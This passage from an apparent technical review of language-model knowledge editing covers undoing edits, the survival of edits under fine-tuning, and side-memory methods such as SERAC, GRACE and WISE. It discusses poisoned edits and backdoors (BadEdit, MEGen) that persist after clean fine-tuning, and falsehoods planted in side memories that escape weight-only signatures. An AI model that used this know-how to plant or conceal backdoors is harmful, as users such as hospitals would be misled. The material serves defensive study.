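Selective reversal got harder as edits accumulated. When Llama 3 had 100 AlphaEdit edits from CounterFact, the gates restored 50% of the chosen facts and kept 57% of the others. With 1,000 edits, they restored 55% of the 50 chosen facts but kept only 44% of the other 950. Jiang and colleagues think the edits increasingly share the same entries of the singular vectors, so shrinking an entry to undo one edit damages another. After 1,000 MEMIT edits, the gates restored 30% and kept 28%, while re-editing restored none. The MEMIT edits had probably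 damaged the model badly, since its predictions had moved very far from the original model's.

Errors in two earlier steps also affect the method. If a classifier wrongly flags a fact as edited, the gates may change a correct answer. If removing the largest components does not restore the original answer, the gates learn from a faulty reference.

### Whether further training removes an edit

People who download a model often fine-tune it for their own task, which might unintentionally remove an edit. In *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Wen and Zhang (2025) found that fine-tuning erases edited facts much more readily than facts from the model's original training.

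*Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) also reports that fine-tuning often weakens edits. The loss was generally greater when the model was smaller or the training changed all the weights, and training data rich in facts increased it further. Fine-tuning shifted the models' internal vectors far more than editing did. This could explain the loss, because an edit stops working if the subject no longer produces the key under which the edit stored the new fact.

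Fine-tuning doesn't reliably bring back the old answer. The model sometimes gave an answer that was neither the original nor the edited one. So a hospital that sees a planted answer disappear after fine-tuning can't conclude that the correct one has returned.

The two studies seem to disagree about whether freezing layers during fine-tuning protects an edit. Wen and Zhang found that freezing the layers associated with the edited facts, so that fine-tuning can't change them, significantly improved retention. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* reports that training only the layers without edits, which freezes the edited ones, was among the better ways to remove edits. The studies may have frozen different layers or used different training. Until someone reconciles the results, a maintainer shouldn't rely on freezing to preserve or remove an edit.

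For beneficial edits, the safest order is to fine-tune first and edit afterwards. A maintainer who has to fine-tune an edited model should retest every edit and repeat those that failed.

Fine-tuning is an unreliable defence against poisoned edits. The BadEdit backdoors and MEGen's film-review backdoor, described earlier, mostly kept working after further training on clean data. One likely reason is that clean data rarely contains the trigger, so the training does not directly change the model's response to it. Fine-tuning may be more likely to change a planted fact about a common drug, because medical training data is likely to mention the drug.

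### Keeping new facts outside the weights

Leaving the original weights unchanged means there is less to undo. Several methods do this by keeping new facts in a side memory, a separate store that the software reads while the model runs.

SERAC, which Mitchell and colleagues introduced in 2022, keeps each edit as text in a list. A small classifier compares every question with the stored edits. If an edit applies, a second model, smaller than the original, answers using that edit; otherwise, the original model answers. Deleting an entry from the list removes the edit completely.

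This approach requires training an additional, smaller model and a classifier, which both take up memory and time. The smaller model also limits the quality of answers about edited facts. If the classifier misses a relevant edit, the user gets the outdated answer, and if it matches a question to the wrong edit, that edit affects an unrelated answer.

GRACE (2023) attaches a table of vectors to one layer. Each entry has a key, a replacement value, and a radius. The key is the vector that the edited prompt produced at that layer. When a new input's vector falls within the radius of a key, the layer returns the stored value instead of its usual output. Inputs outside every radius get exactly the original output, which is why GRACE left unrelated answers unchanged in the tests by Yang and colleagues. But paraphrases of the edited prompt often fall outside too, so the edit doesn't apply to them.

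Deleting a GRACE entry removes its value but may not restore the table exactly. GRACE adjusts the radii of existing entries when a new key lies close to them, and these adjustments remain after the new entry is deleted. A maintainer would need to log the adjustments as well to reverse them.

WISE (2024) copies the second matrix of one feed-forward block and writes all edits into the copy. For each question, a routing rule uses the layer's activations to select either the original matrix or the copy. For Llama 3 8B, the copy would add about 59 million parameters, less than 1% of the model's size. Discarding the copy restores the original model exactly. Removing a single fact from the copy is much harder, because the facts share its weights and can interfere with each other, as they can in the main model.

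Side memories make it easier to undo an edit, but they don't prevent poisoning. An attacker who can write to the memory can plant a falsehood without touching the weights, and a signature that covers only the weights will still be valid. The memory may also be easier to reach, since daily updates require giving more people or programs permission to write to it. In the simulation by Ju and colleagues, models picked up planted answers from a database of old conversations, which shows how such a memory can mislead an unaltered model. A maintainer therefore needs to sign the memory separately, log who added each entry, and check the content of new entries as carefully as any other edit.

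A planted entry is easier for a reviewer to find in SERAC than in GRACE or WISE. SERAC's list is readable text, so the reviewer can check it line by line. GRACE's entries are vectors and WISE's copy is a matrix, so the reviewer needs a reliable log or the detection methods used for ordinary edits.

A memory that supplies facts as text can also mislead a user who can't see what the software adds to the prompt. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *How to Make LLMs Forget*, studied such hidden additions in GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama 3.1 8B. They trained special tokens that, placed between the hidden text and the user's question, make the model ignore the hidden text. The tokens recovered more than 80% of the original answers. Training them requires access to the model, so an outside user of a commercial service could not do it alone. An operator who can see the hidden text can delete it.
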